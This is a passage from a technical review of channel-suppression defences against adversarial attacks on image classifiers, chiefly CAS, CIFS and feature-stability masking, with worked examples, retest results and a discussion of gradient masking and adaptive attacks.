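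Bai and colleagues also counted how often each channel was active on images of a single class. They counted a channel as active if its average exceeded 1 per cent of the largest value among all 512 channels. In the ordinary ResNet-18, some channels were active on almost all clean images and others on hardly any. Adversarial images activated the rare channels much more often and the common ones less often, so the frequencies were more uniform. Adversarial training brought the frequencies for clean and adversarial images closer together, but about 150 of the rarer channels still responded to adversarial images. Bai and colleagues found a similar excess in an adversarially trained 152-layer ResNet when they attacked 5,900 photographs of dogs from ImageNet.

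They concluded that adversarial training corrects the magnitude of the activations but not their uniformity. In their view, the rarely active channels are redundant, contribute little to recognising the class and make the network easier to attack.

### Symptom or cause?

These observations show that channels behave differently under attack, but not that the rarely active channels make the attack possible. The final layer computes its scores only from the 512 averages, so an attack must change some of them to change the prediction. To make the network classify a plane as a bird, for example, an attack has to weaken channels that support "plane" or strengthen channels that support "bird", which clean images of planes seldom activate. Other planes are misclassified as ships or trucks, which involve other channels. Averaged over many planes, the activity would look more uniform even if no channel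 were especially fragile. Adversarial training could reduce this uniformity simply because fewer attacks succeed.

The 1 per cent threshold adds a smaller complication. A channel at 2 per cent of the maximum counts as much as the strongest channel, although it may hardly affect the scores. The threshold also moves with the maximum. If an attack lowers the strongest channel from 5 to 3, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and a channel that stays at 0.04 becomes active. Bai and colleagues found the same general pattern with thresholds of 0.5 and 5 per cent. They warn against comparing frequencies between networks, because each network has a different threshold.

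A better test is to intervene, by suppressing the suspect channels and measuring whether the network becomes more robust.

### How CAS builds its mask

A CAS module sits after a chosen layer. In the main experiments there is one module, after the last group of residual blocks in a ResNet-18. It works as follows:

1. Average each channel k over its positions to get a single number, $\hat f_k$.
2. Feed these averages to an auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer with a weight $M_{k,c}$ for each channel k and class c. Its score for class c is $\sum_k M_{k,c}\hat f_k$.
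3. Take the weights for one class as the mask. In training this is the true class y. At test time the label is unknown, so CAS uses the class ŷ with the highest auxiliary score.
4. Multiply channel k, at every position, by its weight for that class.
5. Pass the rescaled channels to the rest of the network, which makes the final prediction.

The network and the auxiliary classifier learn together from a joint loss. With S modules, it is

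$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x'), y\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, x′ is an adversarial training image, p is the network's final prediction and $\hat p^{\,s}$ is the prediction of the s-th auxiliary classifier. The coefficient β sets the weight of the auxiliary classifiers. Ten steps of PGD on the same joint loss produce x′.

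A channel with a weight near zero for "cat" contributes little to recognising cats, so the cat mask almost removes it. However, these equations don't restrict the weights to between 0 and 1, so the mask can do more than suppress channels. A weight of 1.5 amplifies a channel, and a weight of −0.5 turns an activation of 2 into −1, which reverses the channel's effect on the final score.

The switch from the true to the predicted class matters more. During training, the final layer receives only channels masked for the correct class. It can therefore reduce its loss by learning to recognise the mask, which reveals the label, without learning much more about the image. At test time, it would then tend to repeat the auxiliary classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

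### When the wrong class selects the mask

An illustrative network with two classes and three channels shows the effect of a mistake. The input is an image of a cat, and the attack changes each channel's average by 0.8.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary weights for "cat" (the cat mask) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Auxiliary weights for "dog" (the dog mask) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final weights for "cat" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
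| Final weights for "dog" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activations, clean image | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Activations, attacked image | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

On the clean image, the auxiliary scores are 4.5 for cat and 3 for dog. CAS therefore applies the cat mask, which changes the activations to 4, 0.5 and 0. The final scores are 4.25 for cat and 0.25 for dog, a lead of 4. Without a mask, the same final weights would give cat a lead of 2, so a correct mask makes the network more certain.

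On the attacked image, the auxiliary classifier gives cat 4.1 and dog 4.6, so CAS applies the dog mask. This removes channel 1, the best evidence for a cat, and leaves activations of 0, 1.8 and 2.8. The final scores are 0.9 for cat and 3.7 for dog. Without the mask, they would have been 4.1 and 3.7, and the network would still have correctly chosen cat by a narrow margin.

### The original results

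Bai and colleagues compared three versions of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 and the last epoch of training. For the full CAS network, the white-box attacks used the joint loss, so they took the auxiliary classifier into account. The last column covers NAttack, a black-box attack that searches for perturbations using only the network's outputs, with up to 20,000 queries for each of 1,000 images.

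| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W loss (%) | NAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 | 45.05 |
| With the auxiliary classifier but no mask | 83.42 | 59.81 | 44.20 | 46.27 | – |
| With CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 | 83.32 |

CAS raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 2.5. The PGD-20 gain was also about 2.4 points at the best epoch, so CAS did more than delay robust overfitting. The gain was larger on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where PGD-20 accuracy rose from 42.55 to 51.98 per cent. CAS also raised the PGD-20 accuracy of TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10, by 3.2 and 1.7 points.

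The module's position made a large difference. Placing it after the second group of residual blocks reduced clean accuracy to 71.89 per cent and PGD-20 accuracy to 40.26 per cent. Bai and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary classifier is poor at judging which channels matter in shallow layers because these layers are less closely tied to the class.

They took the version without a mask as evidence that suppression is essential, since the auxiliary classifier alone lowered PGD-20 accuracy to 44.20 per cent. This rules out the auxiliary loss as the source of the improvement. It does not show why the mask helps, because the same result would appear if the mask made adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

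The NAttack result suggests that CAS can keep an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. Against plain adversarial training, NAttack did about as much damage as PGD-20. Against CAS, it left accuracy only about three and a half points below the clean figure, although PGD-20 had shown that about half of the test images could be made to fail within the same budget. Bai and colleagues explain that NAttack, like the C&W loss, relies on the difference between logits, which CAS enlarges. This explains why the attack failed, but a larger difference between logits does not by itself make a network more robust.

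The white-box results are odd in a similar way. With TRADES and CAS combined, accuracy was 65.21 per cent under FGSM and 67.17 per cent under an iterative attack on the C&W loss. The single-step attack lowered accuracy more than the iterative one, which is one of the symptoms of gradient masking listed earlier, although the two attacks used different losses.

Bai and colleagues checked for gradient masking. PGD-20 accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, from 79.15 per cent at 2/255 to 2.48 per cent at 32/255. They also tried EOT and the averaged attack that had defeated k-WTA, which left accuracy at 56.47 and 53.20 per cent respectively. These two attacks are weak tests for masking here, because CAS is not random and both did less damage than PGD-20. A defence can also mask gradients from some attacks even when accuracy falls as the budget grows.

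Under AutoAttack, CAS raised accuracy from 41.90 to 44.74 per cent at the last epoch, but only from 46.58 to 47.40 per cent at the best epoch.

### Moving the target of the attack

Yan and colleagues retested CAS later in 2021 as a baseline for their own channel method. They put CAS modules at the last two residual blocks instead of one at the end, but their networks performed much like the originals. Clean accuracy with CAS was 86.73 per cent, compared with 86.79 in the first paper, and PGD-20 accuracy without CAS was 46.62 per cent, compared with 46.50.

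The main change was to let the attacker choose β. In the original tests, the attack maximised the joint loss used in training. Yan and colleagues varied β from zero, which targets only the final output, to infinity, which targets only the auxiliary classifiers, and also attacked each module separately. The table shows some of their results for CAS, as final accuracy in per cent.

| Target of the attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W loss | PGD-100 |
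|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only (β = 0) | 83.17 | 88.45 | 88.52 | 88.24 |
| Joint loss, β = 1 | 56.36 | 52.86 | 62.34 | 56.02 |
| Joint loss, β = 2 | 56.06 | 49.76 | 54.94 | 50.62 |
| Joint loss, β = 100 | 56.02 | 47.04 | 48.36 | 46.74 |
| First module only | 55.99 | 45.29 | 44.18 | 43.22 |
| Second module only | 82.68 | 87.87 | 87.79 | 87.72 |
| No CAS, ordinary attack | 55.11 | 46.62 | 45.95 | 44.72 |

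The network with CAS had an accuracy of 88.45 per cent when PGD-20 targeted only the final output, which was higher than on clean images. Its accuracy was 45.29 per cent when PGD-20 targeted only the first module, lower than the 46.62 per cent of the network without CAS. The two tests differed only in the loss that the attacker maximised.

The two papers largely agree where they ran similar attacks. With β = 2, Yan and colleagues measured accuracy of 49.76 per cent under PGD-20 and 54.94 per cent with the C&W loss, close to the 48.88 and 53.33 per cent in the original paper. CAS looks better than plain adversarial training under these attacks, but the apparent improvement depends on the attacker continuing to target the final output.

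The table contains other signs of gradient masking. At β = 0, one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD-20. At β = 1, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps raised accuracy from 52.86 to 56.02 per cent, although more steps should normally make an attack stronger. Both anomalies disappear when the attack targets the first module alone.

The original CAS paper already contained a hint of this. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack on the difference between two logits can go wrong when one logit's gradient overwhelms the other's. Its margin decomposition method therefore starts by attacking each logit separately. When Bai and colleagues tested CAS against this attack, accuracy was 49.56 per cent with the joint loss and 46.27 per cent with the auxiliary loss alone. The auxiliary classifier was again the better target, although the lower figure was still above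 the 43.35 per cent for adversarial training without CAS.

It is less certain that CAS makes networks more vulnerable. The 1.3-point loss under PGD-20 could come from chance differences between training runs, but Yan and colleagues found small losses in several comparisons. Under their reduced AutoAttack, CAS lowered accuracy from 44.00 to 42.70 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 40.60 to 39.30 per cent on SVHN. At the best epoch on CIFAR-10, it lowered PGD-20 accuracy by three points. The AutoAttack results conflict with the gains Bai and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the two papers used different numbers of modules. The evidence does not show that CAS reliably improves robustness, though both papers found higher clean accuracy.

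Yan and colleagues also object that the original paper never showed that CAS suppresses the intended channels. They sort channels by relevance, which, unlike activation frequency, separates channels that support a class from those that count against it.

### How choosing a mask can hide gradients

Neither paper isolates the mechanism behind these results. The design of CAS suggests the following explanation, which is an inference from the equations and measurements.

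The CAS mask depends on the image only through the predicted class ŷ. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes ŷ, so the gradient of the final output is computed as if the mask were fixed. That gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker how to make CAS choose a different mask, even though that may be the easiest way to cause an error.

In the three-channel example, the cat mask removes channel 3, and channel 2 counts equally for both classes. Cat's final lead over dog therefore equals the activation of channel 1, which is 4 on the clean image. An attacker following the final output's gradient lowers channel 1 and leaves the other two alone. With changes limited to 0.8, channel 1 falls to 3.2, but the auxiliary classifier still scores cat above dog, 3.7 to 3, so the attack fails.

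The auxiliary classifier's lead is $\hat f_1 - 0.5\hat f_2 - \hat f_3$, which is 1.5 points on the clean image. Its gradient tells the attacker to lower channel 1 and raise the other two. The same limit of 0.8 is now enough to reverse the lead, select the dog mask and change the final answer. (A real attacker changes pixels and can't set channels independently, but the blind spot is the same.)

This would explain why attacking the second module alone was as ineffective as attacking the final output. The second module receives its channels after the first has applied a mask, so its gradient also treats the first mask as fixed. It would also explain why NAttack failed. NAttack needs no gradients, but it uses only the final output, where small movements towards a different mask may not show until the mask changes.

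Oversized logits, which masked the gradients of one model described earlier, are a less likely explanation. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduced that model's accuracy from 79.12 to 40.07 per cent just by replacing the cross-entropy with the C&W loss. Against the final output of CAS, the C&W loss did no better than the cross-entropy, leaving accuracy at 88.52 per cent. The attack succeeded when it was moved to the first module.

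Negative weights in the mask may explain the most puzzling result, that accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy. Suppose the network mistakes a cat for a dog, and the dog mask has a negative weight for a channel that supports cat. The mask reverses the channel's effect, so an attack meant to strengthen the wrong answer may raise this channel. That also raises the auxiliary score for cat and can make CAS switch to the correct mask. The net rise of 1.7 points corresponds to about 170 of the 10,000 test images.

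The other part of the explanation is the true label used in training. If the final layer has learned mainly to recognise the mask, the network's robustness depends on the auxiliary classifier. At the end of a ResNet-18, that classifier averages the channels and applies a linear layer, as the ordinary final layer does. A network that copies the auxiliary classifier's predictions should therefore be about as robust as one without CAS, which is roughly what Yan and colleagues measured.

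They found direct evidence of such copying in a variant of their own method that, like CAS, bases the mask on the single highest-scoring class. When PGD-20 targeted the auxiliary prediction, that prediction and the final one both had 47.24 per cent accuracy, and the final layer did not correct the auxiliary classifier's errors. Other combinations of the two losses did not lower the figure.

An attacker could also try BPDA on the mask. The forward pass would keep the mask of the predicted class, while the backward pass would use an average of all the class masks, weighted by the auxiliary classifier's probabilities. The gradient of the final output would then include the effect of moving towards another mask. This would test whether the accuracy that remains under module-only attacks is itself an overestimate of robustness.

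### Attacks through hidden layers

Attacks on hidden layers are an obvious way to test CAS, and they predate it. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks could resist changes to the input but remain highly vulnerable to changes in their hidden layers. It proposed an attack through these layers and a way of training them to resist it.

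Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, developed a stronger version that works even if the defence has no auxiliary classifiers. The attacker freezes the defended network and trains a small classifier on the output of each residual block, using channel averages and a linear layer as CAS does. PGD then maximises a loss that mixes the logits of one of these classifiers with those of the final output. The attacker tries several mixtures and stops using the hidden classifier on an image once that classifier mislabels it. The second-to-last residual block was usually the most useful target.

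LAFEAT can expose failures that are not visible in the final output. The manifold regularisation defence had a reported robust accuracy of 77.68 per cent, which AutoAttack reduced to 1.35 per cent and LAFEAT to 0.21 per cent. LAFEAT had only a small advantage over AutoAttack on defences without such a problem. For example, the robust accuracy of TRADES was 53.08 per cent under AutoAttack and 52.94 per cent under LAFEAT.

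Yu, Gao and Xu tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10, but not CAS, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the retest by Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues applied a similar idea when they attacked the first module, using a classifier that CAS itself provides.

Yu, Gao and Xu adversarially trained two wide ResNets, one with auxiliary classifiers on its residual blocks. The auxiliary classifiers raised clean accuracy from 79.56 to 83.53 per cent, but accuracy under the LAFEAT attack only from 41.05 to 41.26 per cent. They describe this as better robustness, but a difference of 0.2 points is too small to support that. The gain in clean accuracy is much larger, but it may depend on the set-up, because Bai and colleagues found that adding an auxiliary classifier without a mask lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

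## Does selecting channels by relevance help?

In the paper that retested CAS, Yan and colleagues proposed Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), which rescales channels according to their relevance to the most likely classes. CIFS raised the robust accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-18 by about four points, and it was far more robust than CAS when the attacker targeted its auxiliary classifiers. However, most of the accuracy gain disappears when CIFS is compared with plain adversarial training stopped at its best epoch.

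### Channels that count against the right answer

Yan and colleagues ranked the 512 channels of the penultimate layer by their weight for a class, from most supporting to most opposing. In an ordinary ResNet-18, clean images mainly activated the supporting channels, while PGD-20 images increased the activation of the opposing ones. Adversarial training made the two patterns more similar, but about 150 channels, ranked roughly 350th to 512th, remained much more active on adversarial images than on clean ones. These channels have negative relevance, so their activity lowers the score of the correct class.

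Robustness also varied widely between classes. Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network classified 69.0 per cent of cars correctly but only 25.5 per cent of deer and 16.7 per cent of cats. The most active channels for cars tended to have the largest weights, and so the strongest support for that class, but the most active channels for cats ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues concluded that a defence should suppress channels with negative relevance and make the activity of the others follow their relevance.

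Both patterns partly follow from how the final layer works. An attack can lower a class score only by raising channels with negative weights or lowering channels with positive ones. A class gets a high score when its most active channels have the largest weights, and a high score is harder to overturn. The patterns show which channels attacks change and which classes have a large lead, but they don't explain why the cat class has such a small one. As with CAS, testing the hypothesis requires changing the channels.

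### From relevance to a mask

A CIFS module sits after a chosen layer and works in four steps:

1. An auxiliary classifier, called a probe, computes a score $p_c$ for each class c from the layer's channels.
2. CIFS adds up the k highest scores and computes the gradient of the sum with respect to each channel. This gradient is the channel's relevance.
3. A function that increases with relevance turns each relevance into a multiplier that is never negative.
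4. CIFS multiplies every position of the channel by this number and passes the result to the next layer.

If $\delta_i$ is a small amount added to every position of channel i, its relevance is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_i}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_c(z+\delta)\,\Big|_{\delta=0}$$

where z stands for the layer's activations. The gradient of the network's own final scores would be a more direct measure. But training would then have to differentiate through that gradient, which requires second-order derivatives, or third-order ones with two modules. Yan and colleagues use the probe as a stand-in because these higher derivatives could make training unstable.

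Yan and colleagues compared three functions for the mask. The softmax is written here as in Yan's thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022).

$$\text{sigmoid: } m_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_i}} \qquad \text{softplus: } m_i=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha g_i}\right) \qquad \text{softmax: } m_i=\frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}$$

The following illustration has three channels and a linear probe whose two highest scores are for "cat" and "dog". Because the probe is linear, a channel's relevance is the sum of its weights for these two classes. The illustration uses the values of α and T from the original experiments.

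| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weight for "cat" | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Probe weight for "dog" | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Relevance | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sigmoid mask, α = 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Softplus mask, α = 5 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Softmax mask, T = 1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The sigmoid keeps channels with clearly positive relevance and removes those with clearly negative relevance. The softplus also removes negative channels, but it scales the positive ones roughly in proportion to their relevance, so it can amplify a channel. The softmax multipliers add up to 1, so one channel's multiplier can increase only if others decrease.

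On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20 was 46.64 per cent without CIFS, 49.87 with the sigmoid, 50.38 with the softplus and 51.23 with the softmax. Yan and colleagues take the sigmoid result as evidence for suppressing negative channels, and the further gains as evidence for scaling the positive ones. The further gains could be due to chance, since they are small and the paper reports no spread over repeated training runs. The softmax result also doesn't fit neatly with the explanation that suppressing negative channels helps, because in the example the softmax leaves the negative channel with a twentieth of the strongest channel's multiplier, whereas the sigmoid removes it almost completely.

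The masks did change the intended channels. On images of planes, the sigmoid mask reduced the average activation of most channels ranked below 100th to less than 5 per cent of the maximum. With the softmax, the network relied on a few highly relevant channels and left most of the rest inactive, whereas random dropping tends to spread reliance across more channels. In the earlier linear example, relying on a few strong features limited the damage from an $L_\infty$ attack, but channels deep in a network may behave differently.

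### Training the probes

The main experiments use the softmax mask, k = 2 and modules at the last two residual blocks. One module alone was much less effective, with PGD-20 accuracy of 48.45 per cent at the last block and 47.22 per cent at the block before it, compared with 51.23 per cent for both together. The probe at the last block is a single linear layer. The earlier probe has two layers, because a linear layer separates the classes less well at that depth. Using a single linear layer there hardly affected robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 83.86 to 81.52 per cent.

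The network and its probes learn together from the same joint loss as in CAS, divided by 1 + β. With β = 2 and two modules, the final prediction and the two probes each have a weight of one third. Clean accuracy fell to about 75 per cent at both β = 0.1 and β = 100. Yan and colleagues explain that a low β makes the probes unreliable, so they select the wrong channels, while a high β leaves the final layer poorly trained. CIFS lengthens each training epoch only from 166 to 172 seconds.

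During training, CIFS replaces the probe's top class with the true one, so the mask always includes channels relevant to the right answer. CAS does something similar, which means its final layer can learn to infer the label from the mask. This shortcut should be weaker in CIFS, because its mask is built from two classes and so only narrows down the label.

### Why two classes work better than one

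In the example above, suppose an attack on a picture of a cat makes "dog" the probe's top class. With k = 1, the relevances are the weights for "dog", which are −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The sigmoid mask keeps channel 2 and almost completely removes channel 1, the best evidence for a cat. With k = 2, the mask also takes "cat" into account as long as "cat" ranks second, so it keeps channel 1 and later layers can correct the mistake.

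The true class often comes second. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18 without CIFS, it had the highest score on 46.62 per cent of PGD-20 images, one of the two highest on 71.71 per cent, and one of the three highest on 81.60 per cent. Yan and colleagues also cite evidence that models usually assign attacked images to a similar class, such as another animal, which shares useful channels with the true one.

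They compared masks based on one, two and three classes. The middle columns show how an attack on a probe alone affects that probe's own prediction and the final prediction, in that order. The last column gives final accuracy under the most damaging version of PGD-20.

| Classes in the mask | Clean (%) | Probe attacked, probe's accuracy (%) | Probe attacked, final accuracy (%) | Worst PGD-20 (%) |
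|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With a single class, the final layer repeats the probe's errors. With two classes, the final layer's accuracy is six points higher than the probe's, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the mask purifying the features. A simpler possible explanation is that an attack computed against one classifier usually does less damage to another. This advantage shrank when the attack also accounted for the final layer. Adding a third class slightly worsened the worst-case result, perhaps because it brings in irrelevant channels.

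Using two classes also weakens the original rationale for CIFS. Channel 2 counts against "cat", and an attacker would raise it to turn a cat into a dog. The sigmoid mask keeps this channel almost entirely because it supports "dog" more strongly than it opposes "cat". Channel 3, which the mask removes, counts equally against both classes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A two-class mask can therefore help prevent the network from predicting a third class, such as "ship", but it keeps much of the evidence for the strongest rival class.

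### Attacks on the probes

CIFS passes the test that CAS failed. Yan and colleagues attacked the final output, the probes and several mixtures of the two. Depending on the target, accuracy under PGD-20 ranged from 51.23 to 54.96 per cent, a spread of less than four points, compared with more than 40 for CAS. For every target, PGD-100 lowered accuracy more than PGD-20, and PGD-20 lowered it more than FGSM, as expected when gradients are useful to the attacker.

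This is somewhat surprising, because the CIFS mask has a blind spot like that of CAS. At the last block, the relevances are sums of fixed weights, so the mask depends on the image only through which two classes score highest, and the gradient is again computed as if the mask were fixed. This probably matters less for CIFS because the mask stays the same when the top two classes swap. An attack can change the prediction from cat to dog without changing the mask, so the gradient of the final output remains a good guide for the attack.

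The mask changes only when a third class enters the top two, so an attack might be stronger if it tried to push the true class below two rivals instead of one, which would remove it from the mask. Yan and colleagues report no attack with this aim, although ordinary PGD-20 already pushed the true class out of the top two for 28 per cent of images in the network without CIFS. They also reported the lowest accuracy for any single target. Taking the worst result across targets for each image, as AutoAttack does across its component attacks, could lower the figure for CIFS further.

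### Better robustness or less overfitting?

After 120 epochs, CIFS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every attack tested. Under PGD-100, accuracy rose from 44.72 to 48.70 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. But without CIFS, the network's accuracy under PGD-20 had peaked around epoch 75 and then declined because of robust overfitting. With CIFS, it peaked around epoch 90 and stayed close to that level. The table compares accuracy under PGD-100 at the best and last epochs.

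| Network and dataset | Without CIFS, best (%) | Without CIFS, last (%) | CIFS, best (%) | CIFS, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.47 | 44.72 | 49.76 | 48.70 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.17 | 47.08 | 52.03 | 51.51 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.59 | 45.81 | 48.36 | 47.49 |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFS improves robustness by 4.0 points at the last epoch but only 0.3 at the best epoch. More than nine tenths of the last-epoch gain therefore comes from preventing the late decline. Early stopping prevents the same decline without an extra module, and the early-stopped plain network is slightly more robust than the CIFS network trained to the end. For the WideResNet, which has many more channels, CIFS lowers the best result by 2.1 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing channels reduces the network's capacity, which could explain both the slower overfitting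 and the lower peak.

At the best epoch, CIFS still raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 under the C&W loss. These gains may be partly due to the attacks not running for enough steps. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points with CIFS and 1.2 points without it.

Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, is an exception, because CIFS beat early stopping by about two points under PGD-100. A ten-layer ResNet with CIFS had 65.50 per cent accuracy at the last epoch, compared with 63.36 per cent for the plain network with early stopping and 60.99 per cent at its last epoch. Under PGD-40, however, the early-stopped plain network was one point better than CIFS, at 67.63 per cent.

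Yan and colleagues defend last-epoch comparisons by arguing that overtrained networks tend to overfit. *FGAA* (Kuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many studies follow this practice, but still treats the best epoch as an important reference. A last-epoch comparison shows which network tolerates long training better, but someone who wants the most robust network would stop training both at a suitable point.

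The effect of CIFS also depends on the form of adversarial training. With friendly adversarial training, which makes the training images gradually more adversarial, CIFS raised PGD-100 accuracy from 45.35 to 49.52 per cent. With TRADES, it lowered PGD-100 accuracy from 48.83 to 43.65 per cent, although clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The plain TRADES network was already close to the best-epoch result of ordinary adversarial training, so there may have been little overfitting left to prevent. That would explain why CIFS didn't help, but not why accuracy fell by five points, and Yan and colleagues don't explain the drop.

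The AutoAttack results are less favourable to CIFS than the PGD results. Yan and colleagues used a reduced version of AutoAttack that combines an automatic version of PGD with Square Attack. At the last epoch, CIFS raised accuracy from 44.00 to 46.20 per cent for the ResNet-18 and from 47.20 to 49.75 per cent for the WideResNet. They used only 2,000 test images, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. There are no AutoAttack results for the best epoch. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a ResNet-18 scored 43.65 per cent under AutoAttack with CIFS and 44.28 per cent without it, although it did better with CIFS under PGD-100.

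CIFS did little to close the gap between classes, although Yan and colleagues describe the result as reducing the imbalance. PGD-20 accuracy rose by 5.6 points for cats, to only 22.3 per cent, and by 3.3 points for deer, compared with an average rise of 4.6 points over all ten classes.

### Selecting features that stay stable

A mask based on class relevance can fail when the probe predicts the wrong classes. Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, avoid this dependence by selecting the penultimate features that change least when the image changes slightly. If $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature i on a clean image x and $z_i(\tilde x)$ is its activation on an altered version, the change is

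$$\sigma_i = |z_i(\tilde x) - z_i(x)|$$

Ozfatura and colleagues first assumed an oracle that knows the clean image and can identify the 50 of the 512 features with the largest changes. They set these features to zero in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, during adversarial training, at test time or both.

| Mask in training | Mask at test time | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84.68 | 47.33 |
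| Yes | Yes | 83.18 | 81.63 |
| Yes | No | 80.31 | 44.66 |
| No | Yes | 84.54 | 39.3 |

When the mask was applied in both phases, the network was almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Ozfatura and colleagues conclude that a subset of the features is enough to close the gap between clean and robust accuracy. But in the last row, removing the most altered features from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy by eight points, which suggests that these features are not simply harmful.

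The mask may instead reveal the true label to the network. PGD uses that label to compute its changes to the image, so the features it alters most depend on the label. A network trained with the mask can learn which patterns of missing features go with which class. It is hard to explain otherwise why clean accuracy rose to 89.45 per cent, almost five points above ordinary adversarial training, in a version with softened training labels. The clean images had received masks computed from their attacked versions, so the masks could have carried information about the label. The oracle results therefore do not show how much feature selection could achieve without such information.

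A real defender does not have the clean image and needs a substitute. Ozfatura and colleagues create one with a "compressive counter-adversarial attack", which changes the received image to make its penultimate activations smaller. Starting from the received image $\tilde x$, it takes ten steps of the form

$$\hat x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\hat x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \lVert z(\hat x_t)\rVert_1\right)$$

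This is PGD with the sign reversed and the sum of the activations in place of the loss. The reasoning is that attacks activate extra features, so an image with fewer active features should be closer to the original. The defender can then either compare the new image with the received one and remove the features that differ most (latent masking), or classify the new image directly (latent compression).

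| Method | CIFAR-10, last (%) | CIFAR-10, best (%) | CIFAR-100, last (%) | CIFAR-100, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.33 | 49.3 | 23.87 | 28.61 |
| With latent masking | 63.4 | 67.1 | 28.59 | 30.96 |
| With latent compression | 54.63 | 55.1 | 29.3 | 31.1 |

These are accuracies under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, the gain is about half as large at the best epoch as at the last, so robust overfitting again accounts for much of it. On CIFAR-10, the gains remain large at the best epoch, though clean accuracy is about 2.5 points lower at the last epoch. But both methods used softened labels and the baseline did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting features. With latent masking, last-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 55.1 to 63.4 per cent depending on the amount of softening.

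Ozfatura and colleagues also compare their results with the published 51.23 per cent for CIFS, but the tests differed. The CIFS figure is the lowest from a series of attacks on its probes and final output. For their own method, they report only PGD with 20 and 40 steps, and they describe no attack designed around the counter-attack. Doubling the steps lowered accuracy with latent masking by only half a point, but more steps do not strengthen an attack if the gradient points in the wrong direction. Each counter-attack step uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, and this is a known cause of gradient masking.

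The counter-attack can also overshoot, because the received image may already be ε away from the clean one and the defence can move it another ε in the same direction. To limit this during training, Ozfatura and colleagues kept the new image within ε of the clean one. With latent compression, this raised clean accuracy to 89.85 per cent and PGD-20 accuracy to 55.43 per cent. Clean accuracy may have risen because the network trained on milder perturbations, since the counter-attack could undo part of each attack before the network classified the image. If so, the network's robustness depends heavily on the counter-attack working at test time, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

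Other defences that run an optimisation on each test image have fared badly under such attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine of them, not including this one, and found that none was significantly more robust than good networks without test-time optimisation. The accuracy under attack of one defence, which altered the image with a single gradient step, fell from a reported 65.07 per cent to 12.6 per cent. Four of the nine weakened a network that was already robust. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can be less effective against procedures with many steps, so a failed BPDA attack would not establish robustness. For some defences, they instead computed adversarial examples on the underlying network and transferred them to the defended one. This test would also suit the counter-attack.

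## Is it better to rescale suspect features than to remove them?

In the few experiments that compare the two directly, rescaling suspect features works slightly better than removing them. The newest rescaling modules beat plain adversarial training under AutoAttack by two to three points, which CAS and CIFS fail to do in the same tests. But most of the largest gain comes from the extra training losses and remains when the module is turned off. Better training recipes make the same network even more robust without a module.

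### Repairing fragile features

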